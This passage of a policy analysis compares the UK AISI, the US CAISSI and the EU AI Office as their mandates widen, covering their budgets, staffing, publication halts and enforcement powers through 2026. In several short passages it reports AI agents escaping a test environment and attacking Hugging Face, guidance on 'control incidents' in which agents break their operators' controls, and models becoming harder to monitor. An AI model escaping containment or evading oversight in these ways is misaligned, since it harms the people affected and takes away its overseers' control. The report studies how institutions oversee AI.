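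At the same hearing, Burnham said organisations had reported more AI-assisted cyberattacks in November than in the previous six months combined. One attack, which officials suspected had involved AI tools, had hit the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays state benefits. He ordered an investigation and a review of every department's defences. A halt in benefit payments is more visible than the risk from self-improving AI, so ministers are likely to want help with cyberattacks first.

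### New requests

Burnham gave AISI several new tasks. It is to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. He also offered its expertise to AI companies that want independent tests of their models, and its "capabilities and expertise" to other countries.

These requests all concern the safety of advanced AI, so AISI is not taking on a new kind of harm. Its founders had also expected it to share knowledge abroad and promote common testing practices. The requests change the kind of work AISI does more than the subject, because researchers who draft standards for diplomats or train a foreign institute have less time to test models. The Treasury's description of the £120 million included technical standards but not help for other countries, so AISI may have to do less of something else to provide that help.

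Some of these tasks could make severe-risk work easier. Companies that ask AISI for an independent test have to give it access, and Burnham suggested that independent experts might work inside the AI laboratories. Countries that rely on AISI's help might object if Washington tried to cut it off again. The benefits depend on who accepts the offer, because AISI would learn far more from testing an unreleased frontier model than from testing an ordinary customer-service system, which would mostly use up staff time.

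### Should AISI support commercial testers?

Cavanaugh and Camilleri also want AISI to help build up the British market in AI assurance, the business of testing AI systems and checking that they meet a standard. They acknowledge that this would need "a conscious political decision to widen its mandate". They say the industry around AISI has created 12,500 jobs and adds more than £1 billion a year to the economy. The government has estimated that it could be worth nearly £20 billion a year by 2030 with the right support.

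AISI would contribute in two main ways. It would keep developing Inspect until public bodies, laboratories and testing firms all used it as their standard tool, which would lower start-up costs for new firms. It would also help the government decide what to require of firms that test AI for critical infrastructure. The UK Accreditation Service, the national body that approves testers and certifiers, could then certify firms that met the requirements.

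Their main reason is that AISI can no longer count on early access to models. They argue that it needs to prove its worth in other ways, especially as other British public bodies and American nonprofits take up similar work. IMF managers used much the same reasoning when they expanded into climate and health to stay relevant. An institute with useful work to do during the next interruption would be easier to defend in a spending round. British testing firms might lobby for it too.

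The authors also warn that AISI must not overstretch its technical staff, whom they call its "most critical asset", and should avoid becoming a research funder or leading the use of AI in public services. AISI already funds some research. Its Challenge Fund gives up to £200,000 per project, so spending the full £5 million means choosing and supervising at least 25 projects, and someone with technical knowledge has to read the applications.

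They also note, correctly, that doing less testing before release would free up capacity, but this testing is a large part of AISI's severe-risk work. A growing industry would give ministers new figures every year on jobs, contracts and exports, for example, whereas a flaw that AISI finds and a company quietly fixes produces almost none. The multitask model predicts that managers under pressure would move staff towards work on the market, and that ministers would approve.

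Carrigan's findings on agencies that support and restrain the same companies are another reason for caution. AISI is not a regulator, so the conflict would be milder than at the Minerals Management Service. But if AISI helped firms grow and also helped set the standard they must meet, it would have a reason to favour a standard that many British firms could meet.

Of the proposal's two parts, improving Inspect for commercial users would help AISI much more than work on procurement rules and advice to individual firms. AISI uses Inspect for its own tests, so these improvements can also speed up its work on dangerous capabilities, and outside testers may find faults that its own staff have missed. Another body could take on most of the procurement and advisory work, with occasional technical help from AISI. A larger British market would not give AISI earlier access to American models, because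 commercial testers need the companies' permission too.

AISI also needs new political supporters less in late 2026 than an institute with a frozen budget would. It won its latest budget increase without any role in the assurance market. The case for the wider mandate would be stronger if alarm about AI faded and ministers began looking for savings, but by then AISI might struggle to get the extra staff the new work requires.

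## The US center: new tasks, a flat budget and closer political control

The US AI Safety Institute, the American counterpart of AISI, also got a new name in 2025. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick added tasks to its mandate that June, but Congress kept its appropriation at $10 million a year. In 2026 the White House gave classified cyber testing to other agencies, reportedly stopped some of the center's publications and brought its staff closer to the president's advisers. If the center now does less visible work on severe risks, the added tasks are only one possible reason.

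### Three names and one major change of tasks

The center is part of NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency. The Biden administration founded it in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, and Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). By October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). President Trump had ordered the executive branch to use "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", according to Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026).

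The center's third name seems to have changed little except the vocabulary. MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* quotes the 2025 announcement, which made the center industry's "primary point of contact" in the government. The current task list, on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page, opens with the same role. The table compares that list with the center's work under its first name.

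| Subject | As the US AI Safety Institute | Task list since June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks and weapons | Draft guidance on misuse; testing before release with the UK institute | Kept: cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons |
| AI companies | Voluntary sharing of details about new models | Enlarged: industry's main contact in government |
| Foreign models | No evaluation on NIST's list of updates | Added: capabilities, adoption, backdoors, foreign influence |
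| Other governments | Network for a common understanding of AI safety | Changed: resist "burdensome" foreign rules, seek US dominance in standards |
| AI-made images, sound and text | Research funding announced with the network | Not listed |

Severe risks were already a prominent part of the institute's work before it was renamed. SIIA's *Request for Comment on NIST 800-1* (2024), a letter from a software trade association, responds to the institute's draft guidance on the misuse of "dual-use" models, which can serve both useful and harmful ends. Cyber, biological and chemical risks stayed on its agenda after the change of administration.

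The word "safety" is gone, and the current list doesn't mention losing control of AI. The list also directs the center to focus on "demonstrable risks". Testers can demonstrate that a model writes working attack code, but they can't easily demonstrate that a future model would escape its operators. Managers who read the phrase strictly would therefore have a reason not to work on that danger.

They have not read it that strictly. In October 2026 NIST and the US cybersecurity agency CISA, working with the National Security Agency (NSA), published ten voluntary practices for companies that train and test AI agents. According to *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* (gHale, 2026), the document defines a "control incident" as an agent taking significant actions that nobody instructed and that break its operator's controls. It recommends that companies watch for such incidents, check that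 they are contained before restarting an agent, and notify the government. This is work on loss of control, even if the task list describes it differently.

On balance, Lutnick's change broadened the center's mandate, because the center kept its national security testing and gained several other tasks. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), told MacKenzie that the "core mission" continued under a new name. A month later, the administration's AI Action Plan gave the center more work, though mostly as nonbinding recommendations.

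### Do the new tasks help with the old ones?

Evaluating Chinese models overlaps heavily with work on severe risks. In NIST's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), testers gave the Chinese model ten tasks that involved building software attacks, and it refused none. It also answered sensitive biological questions more often than the American models tested. Its weights are open, so anyone can download it, run it privately and remove its safeguards. A criminal may find such a model more useful than a stronger American one that its developer can monitor and switch off.

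Staff can also run the same tests on American models. Once they have built a test of attack skills, running it on another model takes much less work than building it did. In the earlier staff-day illustration, each day spent on a new task had to yield just under a third of a day's prevention to avoid diluting prevention overall, and evaluations of foreign models probably yield at least that much. But these evaluations also cover skills less directly tied to severe risk. Of the nine benchmarks that NIST used to measure GLM-5.2's capabilities, two concerned cyberattacks and three were school or student mathematics competitions.

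Serving as industry's contact point also helps somewhat with testing. The center can't compel companies to submit models, so it needs people who maintain good relations with them. But companies may also contact it about export rules, government contracts or standards, and answering those requests does not help test models for bioweapons risks.

Resisting foreign regulation overlaps least with the center's work on severe risks. It requires diplomats and lawyers more than biologists, and it could weaken severe-risk work abroad if American officials oppose a safety rule because it burdens American firms. It also makes the center an advocate for the companies whose models it examines. Carrigan linked this kind of conflict to poor performance, though the conflict is milder here because the center has no power to restrain anyone directly.

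According to NIST, the center also agreed with the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for the government, to help evaluate AI systems that federal agencies may purchase. Agencies will notice quickly if this help is late, but they would not notice if a study of biological misuse slipped by six months. Under the multitask model, we would therefore expect staff under pressure to delay the study.

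### A flat appropriation

Sources give three different figures for the center's funding. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* (2026) reports that the center received $10 million in fiscal year 2026, which began in October 2025, the same as in each of the previous two years. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, puts the center's 2026 operating budget at about $15 million. ARI's letter to Congress mentions $55 million for AI work.

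The first two figures differ because IFP includes a $10 million loan to the center from a federal fund for modernising government technology. IFP spreads the loan over fiscal years 2025 and 2026, and adding half of it, $5 million, to the 2026 appropriation gives $15 million. The $55 million covers AI research and measurement across all of NIST. According to ARI (2026), the center received $10 million of it, so the remaining $45 million went to other parts of the agency.

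| Fiscal year | Appropriation | Share of loan | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $10 million | none | $10 million |
| 2025 | $10 million | about $5 million | about $15 million |
| 2026 | up to $10 million | about $5 million | about $15 million |
| 2027 (White House request) | $27 million | none | $27 million |

The table divides the loan evenly, which is an assumption for 2025. The loan was for evaluating dual-use capabilities, improving risk management and helping federal agencies use AI securely, a narrower purpose than the center's new mandate. The money therefore worked somewhat like an earmark for testing, and it predated both the new name and the Action Plan. The loan period ended in September 2026. Without a larger appropriation, the center's budget would fall by a third just as its staff take on more work.

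IFP estimated that a limited version of the center, able to run basic tests on the main risks and draft simple standards, would need $26 million a year, and that doing everything in the Action Plan would take at least $84 million. The higher figure deserves some caution because IFP wants a larger center and relied partly on conversations with organisations that test AI, which may gain from more government spending on testing. But even the lower figure is more than double the appropriation.

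The center's budget has stayed at $10 million. If it had spent all of that on severe risks before 2025, every dollar it later moved to another task would reduce spending on those risks, except where the tasks overlap. With a budget of $27 million, it could spend almost two-thirds on other tasks and still spend as much on severe risks as before.

The administration shares responsibility for the shortage with Congress. NIST has a research account of roughly $1.1 billion, and IFP reports that NIST's leaders can reallocate about 70% of it. The $16 million the White House wants to add for new testing is about 2% of that share. The administration could have paid for much of the wider mandate without a vote in Congress, though at the expense of other NIST laboratories.

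### Staff and directors

Public accounts describe the center as tiny without saying how many people work there. IFP estimates that one technical employee costs about $350,000 a year, including benefits and overheads. At that rate, $10 million would pay for at most about 28 people and $15 million for 42, if the center spent nothing on computing, contractors or travel. The center probably has fewer people on its own payroll, although other agencies can lend it staff.

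Departures badly hurt a group of that size. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told Congress that the specialists the center needs could easily earn more in private companies. He suggested recruiting them for limited "tours of duty". This might bring in people with recent experience of frontier models, but the center would lose knowledge of how its tests work each time one of them left.

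The center also lost two directors within four months. In April 2026 Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, left after four days as director. Khanna (2026), a letter from the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, reports that many people blamed his departure on the administration's hostility to his former employer. Chris Fall took over that month and resigned in July. According to Bennet (2026), a department official said everyone had understood Fall's appointment to be temporary. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, also became the center's acting head. Officials expected to name a permanent successor within weeks but had not done so by early November.

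An acting head who also runs a whole agency has less time to recruit specialists or defend a small unit's budget. The effects on testing may take longer to appear. The center released its GLM-5.2 assessment three days before the news of Fall's resignation and a joint study with AISI three days after it. Staff had done most of that work by then, so these dates are weak evidence about projects a permanent director would have started.

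### What the center published

NIST published at least three evaluations of named models between the June 2025 renaming and the reported halt in June 2026. All three examined Chinese models. Two more followed in July.

| Model | Published | Main subjects |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek models | September 2025 | Performance, cost, security, censorship |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Late 2025 | Cyber, software, science, mathematics |
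| DeepSeek V4 Pro | May 2026 | Overall capability compared with the frontier |
| GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | Overall capability, cyber, agent security, safeguards |
| Kimi K3 (with AISI) | July 2026 | Cyber |

Before the halt, the center's most regular subject was how Chinese and American capabilities compared. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported that DeepSeek lagged in performance, cost, security and adoption. NIST found Kimi K2 Thinking only modestly better than an earlier DeepSeek model. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) put that model about eight months behind the frontier. Such estimates matter for severe risks because they indicate how soon anyone who can download a model will have access to a dangerous ability. They also matter for trade policy and national pride, which may explain why officials were happy to publish them.

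Biology was much less visible. The first two evaluations did not list it as a separate subject, and the GLM-5.2 report tested whether the model would answer sensitive questions, but not whether its answers were accurate. The center may still have been working on biological weapons, since officials have obvious reasons to keep detailed results private.

The center's guidance from the same period dealt mainly with methods. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments on how to run such tests reliably, and other papers covered statistics and post-release monitoring. As with the international network's guidance, how useful this work is for addressing severe risks depends on what testers choose to measure.

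### Executive Order 14409 and the publication halt

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which assigned a central part of the center's subject area to other agencies. According to a letter released by Senator Budd's office (2026), the Treasury Secretary and the directors of the NSA and CISA must create a classified process for measuring the cyber abilities of advanced models. They also decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director then decides when to share assessments with developers and researchers.

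This division of labour is sensible in some respects. The center leads unclassified evaluations, while the NSA has more cyber specialists and knows which weaknesses foreign governments exploit. The government's total work on cyber risk may therefore have grown even if the center's part shrank. According to the letter, the order also did not change biological and chemical testing.

Reports emerged a week later that the administration had told the center to stop publishing on the capabilities of leading models. *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) attributes this to several people familiar with the matter. The government had a plausible reason for secrecy, since a detailed account of which models can break into which systems could help criminals choose which model to use.

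The halt was partial. The GLM-5.2 report came out in July and included results for American models. On a test of building attacks from known software flaws, Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 57%, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 41% and GLM-5.2 21%. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study with AISI, found that in one of ten attempts Kimi K3 completed a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The center also assessed another Chinese model, GLM-5.3, which appeared in August.

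The center seems to have stopped publishing reports devoted to leading American models, as well as findings about Chinese propaganda and censorship. Khanna objected to the loss of the propaganda and censorship findings because the administration had told the center, in its own Action Plan, to study the subject and publish where appropriate. The July report on GLM-5.2 has sections on cyber capability and safeguards but none on censorship. The center dropped a less severe subject from that report and kept severe ones, which is the opposite of what the dilution claim predicts for published work.

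Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, objected on different grounds. In the letter of 26 June, he supported a role for the NSA but asked the White House to let the center continue its mission alongside the agency and publish where possible. He argued that published findings help outside researchers and companies improve their own tests. He also praised the center for warning businesses about security flaws in DeepSeek's models.

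Secrecy extended beyond the center's reports. In August the White House finished a voluntary framework for testing frontier models before release, but did not disclose the document, the measures or the starting date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). A nonprofit, the Protect Democracy Project, sued for the records and reached an agreement with the government in September. The administration then declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

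Secret testing can still protect people, because the government can warn a company privately about a dangerous flaw. But secrecy also hurts the center, because Congress decides its appropriation, and members who can't see its results have less reason to raise it. In the multitask model, hiding the results of prevention lowers the credit managers get for it, which makes visible tasks such as help with procurement more attractive.

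### Support in Congress and the missing money

The center has attracted wide support since it took on its new tasks. More than 20 organisations, including AI safety groups, universities and SIIA, signed ARI's April 2026 letter asking for more money for it. OpenAI has also asked policymakers to increase its funding. Kratsios told a House hearing in July that the center "can certainly benefit from more resources".

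On 25 June the House Science Committee voted unanimously for H.R. 9363, a bill by the California Republican Jay Obernolte to make the center permanent in law. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the bill would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032 and rename the center again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation. Obernolte called the sum "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, then withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew the right figure. Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, said she would have supported the amendment.

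The bill's last reported step was committee approval. Even if both chambers pass it, Congress would still have to appropriate the money, because an authorisation only permits later spending. The bill would protect the center from a secretary who wanted to close it, but it would also limit how many specially recruited technical experts the center could hire. Obernolte proposed removing that limit, then withdrew that proposal too.

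Two other plans are less certain. Obernolte and the Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan have drafted a larger package that combines the center with safety rules for frontier models and federal limits on many state AI laws. Similar vote trading produced the IAEA's budget deal. The package could win over members who care little about testing, but opponents of overriding state laws might vote against all of it. Another bill, the EPIC Act, would create a foundation through which charities and companies could support NIST. Donations might pay for fellowships and equipment, but if AI developers became large donors, the center would depend on companies whose models it tests.

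So far Congress has enacted only the annual appropriation, which did not rise after the mandate changed. This weakens the claim that new tasks bring stronger backing. The best evidence for that claim is the White House request of $27 million for 2027. IFP reports that officials prepared the request before the release of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, so alarm at those models cannot explain it. The proposed $16 million expansion would pay for rapid testing of frontier systems, evaluations of Chinese models and comparisons of progress in the US and abroad. Work on China may therefore have helped officials justify money for testing in general.

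Budd's letter is further evidence for the same view, because the center's reports on DeepSeek gave Budd, a member of the president's party, a reason to defend the center. Khanna, a Democrat, wanted more work on Chinese propaganda and on Kimi K3's cyber abilities. But supporters of an added task may insist on that task when money is short. Khanna's questions would lead to more money for severe-risk work only if Congress funded both subjects.

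Alarm about severe risks now seems to be the stronger source of support. At the July hearing, Obernolte cited OpenAI's disclosure that week that one of its models had attacked Hugging Face, and said the incident underscored the urgency of the center's mission. An institute devoted only to severe risks could have used the same argument, but it might no longer have existed, because an administration that disliked the word "safety" could have closed it in 2025. Nobody can test that possibility, but it is a serious argument for the renaming.

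### Reporting to the White House

The White House began taking a larger role in the center well before the autumn. According to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relays a report by The Information, around April Lutnick invited two White House officials, Kratsios and national cyber director Sean Cairncross, to help manage it. In October the administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to both men. An official said poor coordination with the Commerce Department had shown the need to bring the center's leaders closer to decisions on AI.

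The arrangement was still informal in November. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, cites two former officials who said a White House office had recently asked the center's officials to report to it. Critics fear political appointees could alter or suppress findings on cybersecurity and bioweapons to please the technology industry. Others hope closeness to the president will bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money. The story puts the center's allocation at $10 million, about one-eighth of AISI's annual budget, so the extra money had not yet arrived.

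Both effects could occur together. A test result is more useful if it reaches someone who can delay a release or order agencies to repair their systems. In September the White House had asked companies to let the US government test new models before AISI did, so it clearly wanted such results. But the same officials want American companies to stay ahead of Chinese ones, so they would not welcome a finding that a leading American model is unsafe. ABC News reports fears of interference but no known case of altered findings.

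The change also makes the center more dependent on one person, the president. Liu found that international organisations tend to follow their most important funder, and a small office inside a government has even less room to resist. If the president's interest in AI risk fades, three senior officials at the White House would be poorly placed to keep attention on it. At NIST they at least worked for an agency with a long-standing reputation for impartial measurement.

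### Separating the causes

The Commerce Department widened the center's task list in June 2025. The reported halt, the loss of Burns and the new reporting line came between April and November 2026, and the White House was involved in all three. This timing allows a rough comparison, because any decline between June 2025 and April 2026 could be due to the wider tasks and the flat budget but not to the later events.

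During those months the center published on Chinese models and testing methods, whereas its predecessor had also published a test, done with AISI, of an unreleased model. This looks like a shift away from examining the most advanced American systems, but it is weak evidence that the center did less work on severe risks. The center may have continued such tests under private agreements with companies, or the new administration may have preferred to publish bad news about Chinese models.

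Secrecy affects what outsiders can see more than what the center does. The center could run as many tests of American models after June 2026 as it did before, but outsiders would see fewer results. Turnover should mainly slow hiring and new projects. Political control could change which dangers staff examine and what they conclude, and those changes would be the hardest to detect if the results stay secret.

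The center's publications in autumn 2026 suggest that its work on severe risks was not shrinking by then. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), a draft open for comment until 22 February 2027, followed the October guidance on uncontrolled agents. It covers how to measure "uplift", the extra ability that people gain from using AI. Uplift studies are one way to find out whether a model would help a novice make a weapon, but they take more skill and time than automated tests because they usually need human participants. A center with money for a few dozen people could carry out very few of them, even without its other tasks.

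## Adding legal powers to a body that also promotes AI: the EU AI Office

The EU's AI Office has legal powers that AISI and CAISI lack. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information about the most capable AI models, test them, and fine companies that refuse to cooperate. The same office encourages European companies to use more AI, and in July 2026 EU legislators also put it in charge of supervising a large class of AI products. Its work on severe risks therefore competes with promotion and ordinary product regulation, but has a firmer legal basis than the same work at AISI or CAISI.

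### Promotion and enforcement in one office

The office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, not an independent agency. KAN's *European AI Office* places it in the department for communications networks, content and technology. The Commission formed it in 2024 by reorganising a unit that already worked on AI, as Kroet (2024) reported.

According to the European Commission's *European AI Office* page, the office enforces the rules for general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and include the models behind chatbots. It also runs policies to promote the use of AI. For example, the Apply AI Strategy of October 2025 aims to get more small and medium-sized companies using AI, and GenAI4EU supports new uses in 14 industrial sectors and the public sector.

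One of the office's six units, AI Safety, aims to prevent large-scale harm from the most advanced models, according to 80,000 Hours' *European Union, AI Office*. The Regulation and Compliance unit investigates companies and handles penalties, according to TechRepublic's *What is the EU’s AI Office?* The other four units cover research and robotics, innovation policy, AI for societal good, and health.

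Like the IAEA, the office promotes a technology and also checks on the people who use it. But it mostly helps small European firms adopt AI, while it has most reason to worry about the companies building frontier models, which are mostly American and Chinese. Its two roles would conflict more if it had to investigate a European developer such as France's Mistral, which many European politicians want to succeed.

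### What counts as a systemic risk

The EU's 2024 AI Act uses the term "systemic risk" for dangers that come from the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. Such a risk must be able to spread widely through the products that companies build on a model. It must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either because many people use the model or because it could harm public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. This is broader than catastrophic risk, since damage to fundamental rights can qualify even if nobody dies.

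The Act presumes that a general-purpose AI model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ calculations, and the Commission can add other models to this class. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model (including by attacking it to find weaknesses), reduce the systemic risks it finds, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft.

A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, turns these duties into specific steps. Its safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk, and it narrows the broad legal term considerably. Developers who sign it must always examine four dangers:

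- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- loss of control over the model
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of people

Companies that sign the safety chapter of the EU's AI code of practice promise to decide in advance how much risk they will accept, test each model against that limit, and send the AI Office a report on the model when they release it. They also promise to report incidents by fixed deadlines, such as five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. A company that does not sign has the same duties under the AI Act but must find another way to show that it meets them.

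At least three of the four dangers are severe risks even under a narrow definition. The safety unit therefore has a list of subjects that companies must report on, whatever the Commission's other priorities that year.

### The powers that began in August 2026

The developers' duties took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for a year. Since 2 August 2026, the office has been able to demand documents, obtain access to models to evaluate them, order companies to fix problems, and impose fines, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a report by the Chinese outlet Yicai. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) puts the maximum fine at 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million. The Commission can also restrict a model's access to the European market.

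AISI had no such recourse when Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1. But the AI Act covers models that companies put on the EU market. A developer that keeps a model in its own laboratory, or offers it only to American organisations, may be beyond the office's reach. This gap is serious because a model can do damage before anyone sells it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, escaped from a test environment. Yicai reported that Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the attack from a company blog post.

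### What the Digital Omnibus added

In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a law to simplify the AI Act. The proposal included giving the AI Office more of the supervision that the Act had left to national authorities. The Commission argued that a single supervisor would spare companies conflicting decisions, and that member states were struggling to find specialists. Parliament approved the final version by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*.

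The new powers concern AI systems, which are finished products such as chatbots or tools for screening job applicants, rather than the models inside them. The AI Act already let the office supervise a system if the same company had made both the system and its underlying general-purpose model. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026), as adopted, made the office the only supervisor of these systems and extended its role in several ways.

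| Task | Terms in the adopted text |
|---|---|
| Supervise systems whose model comes from the same company or corporate group | Sole responsibility, except for regulated products, critical infrastructure, the courts, and some systems from police, border and financial bodies |
| Supervise AI in the largest online platforms and search engines | Sole responsibility, whoever made the model |
| Receive reports of serious incidents with the high-risk systems among these | Must pass the information to national authorities promptly |
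| Answer national authorities that suspect a violation | Must say within four months whether it will act |
| Check certain high-risk systems before they go on sale | Must delegate the tests to approved outside bodies, which the company pays |
| Run a "sandbox", where companies try out new systems under supervision | Optional |

For this work, the office can enter business premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and demand access to AI systems. It can also charge a company up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day it disobeys an order.

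The office's mandate has clearly broadened, and the additions lean towards common, visible harms. Legislators left national authorities to oversee AI in power grids and water supplies, where a failure could endanger many people at once. But the office is now responsible for an image generator on a major social network that undresses people in photographs. The EU's ban on such systems began to apply on 2 December 2026. Victims, journalists and members of Parliament will notice quickly if the office fails to enforce it.

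### Whether staff and money came too

In the financial statement that the Council of the EU published with the proposal, the Commission estimated that the new tasks would take 53 full-time staff. This is more than the whole safety unit had in June 2026. The office expected to move 15 people from other work and to need 38 new ones. The Commission acknowledged that its current staff were enough only for the office's existing tasks.

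The estimated cost was €4.1 million in 2026 and €7.7 million in 2027, all from existing budgets. In 2027, about €6.3 million would come from the AI section of the EU's Digital Europe Programme, which funds the development and spread of digital technology. The plan would therefore move money from promotion to supervision, the opposite of what critics of mixed mandates usually fear.

The plan allowed about €101,000 a year for each of 48 contract and seconded staff. IFP estimated that one technical employee at the American center would cost $350,000, including overheads. The two figures cover different costs, but the gap suggests the Commission planned to hire more lawyers and case handlers than people who could get a job at a frontier laboratory.

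None of these numbers became law. Under the adopted text, the office "shall be allocated adequate resources", but only through the EU's normal budget process. In the preamble, legislators asked for enough permanent staff with technical expertise and again gave no figure. They allowed the office to recover its enforcement costs from companies that break the rules, though only after a successful case. Fines go into the EU's general budget, so the office can't fund more model testing by winning cases.

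Legislators also added exceptions to the Commission's plan and made the sandbox optional, so the work may take somewhat fewer than 53 people. They still gave the office firm new duties but promised resources only in general terms.

### How many people work there

Published figures for the office's staff come from different sources and do not always count the same people.

| Date | Total staff | Safety unit | Recruitment |
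|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | About 60 | Not yet formed | About 80 more planned |
| 2025 | Over 125 | No figure | 35 more planned |
| June 2026 | Over 140 | Over 40 | No figure |
| July 2026 | No figure | 36 | No figure |
| August 2026 | About 165 | No figure | Still recruiting |

The first row follows from Kroet's report that the office would employ 140 people and still had to hire about 80 of them. The 2025 figures come from Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. The source for June 2026 is Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, as reported in Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. After the news about Mythos, a Polish member of Parliament had asked whether the EU had the expertise to enforce its rules. Virkkunen replied that most of the safety unit had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity.

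*EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) gives the lower number for July. Some people may have left, or the two counts may include different staff. The total of 165 is a rough figure from the news site Forkast. If it is right, the office grew by about 25 people over the summer, fewer than the 38 the Commission wanted for the new tasks alone. If the safety unit also stayed at about 40 people, its share of the staff fell from 29% to 24%.

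The unit is small for its job. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, argued in December 2024 that the safety and compliance units together needed at least 200 people. The office also competes with AISI for specialists. Transformer reported that at least two people had moved from Brussels to AISI in 2025, and that AISI's initial funding was more than double the AI Office's €46.5 million.

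### What the office has done since August

The AI Office sent model developers its first formal requests for information in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, three weeks after the office's powers began, while Forkast dates them to 29 August. Forkast reports that the requests went to more than 30 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. One set of questions covered safety and security, and the other covered copyright and transparency. The office had issued no fines by early September.

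In November the Commission again questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about recent safety incidents (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). It asked how many incidents there had been, how they affected the EU, and what the companies had changed as a result. It also asked about reports that the newest models are becoming harder to monitor, which bears directly on loss of control. That month the AI Office briefed its advisory forum on AI capabilities, incidents and the use of AI to automate AI research.

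Other work from the same months had little to do with severe risks. The office opened channels for complaints from the public, whistleblowers and companies that build on other companies' models. It worked with the EU's agency for fundamental rights to draft a template for organisations that must assess how a high-risk system affects people's rights. More than 180 organisations signed a code on labelling AI-made content. The AI Board, where member states coordinate their work on the Act, opened its November meeting with news of the European AI Innovation Month and a summit on AI adoption. Members also heard about plans for an industrial AI strategy.

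Severe risks were therefore prominent in the office's enforcement work, but they made up only part of its output. The published record does not show how many staff worked on each subject. The only enforcement steps against developers in that record are requests for information, which take far less technical skill than testing a model. In an open letter that Uuk describes, three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers urged EU leaders to go further, with evaluations, fines and the removal of models from the market if necessary. They pointed out that the strictest duties rely on what developers say about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check those statements.

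### Do legal duties protect severe-risk work?

The Digital Omnibus is good evidence that they do. Under pressure to lighten the AI Act, legislators postponed its rules for high-risk systems until December 2027 and August 2028, but they did not change the systemic-risk duties, and the office's powers over models began on schedule. In Britain, by contrast, Peter Kyle could set aside AISI's work on bias with a written statement. A commissioner who wanted developers to stop assessing systemic risks would have to persuade Parliament and the member states to change the law, although revising the code of practice would be easier.

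However, most of these duties fall on developers, not on the office. The Act says the office "may" evaluate a model but sets no minimum number of evaluations, so managers could go a year without one and break no rule. But the Omnibus gives the office four months to answer a national authority's complaint about a product. The multitask model predicts that short-staffed managers will meet the deadline and put off the evaluation, and the law gives them another reason to do so.

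The routine work is already considerable. The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) lists 12 sets of guidelines that officials were preparing on the AI Act, covering subjects such as high-risk classification, transparency and quality management. None was about systemic risk. *Brussels Just Started Asking for Proof* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the agenda of the AI Board's September meeting to the operating plan of a regulator with an active caseload. The agenda included cooperation on product supervision and checks before sale, as well as enforcement priorities and recent AI incidents.

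The Commission holds that the two kinds of work support each other, arguing in its financial statement that staff who evaluate a company's model will also understand the products the company builds on it. This is plausible in some cases. For example, an investigation into how users got round a chatbot's safeguards could reveal weaknesses that someone seeking advice on a pathogen could also exploit. But the safety unit would learn little about weapons or loss of control from most questions about labels, paperwork or bias in hiring software.

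The office's separate units also offer some protection, because lawyers in Regulation and Compliance can handle many product cases without taking time from the people who test models. The 15 people the Commission planned to move were mainly legal, procedural and administrative staff, so the safety unit might lose few of its specialists. The greater danger is that the next 30 posts go to casework because complaints are piling up, while the safety unit stays at 40 staff and the number of frontier models grows.

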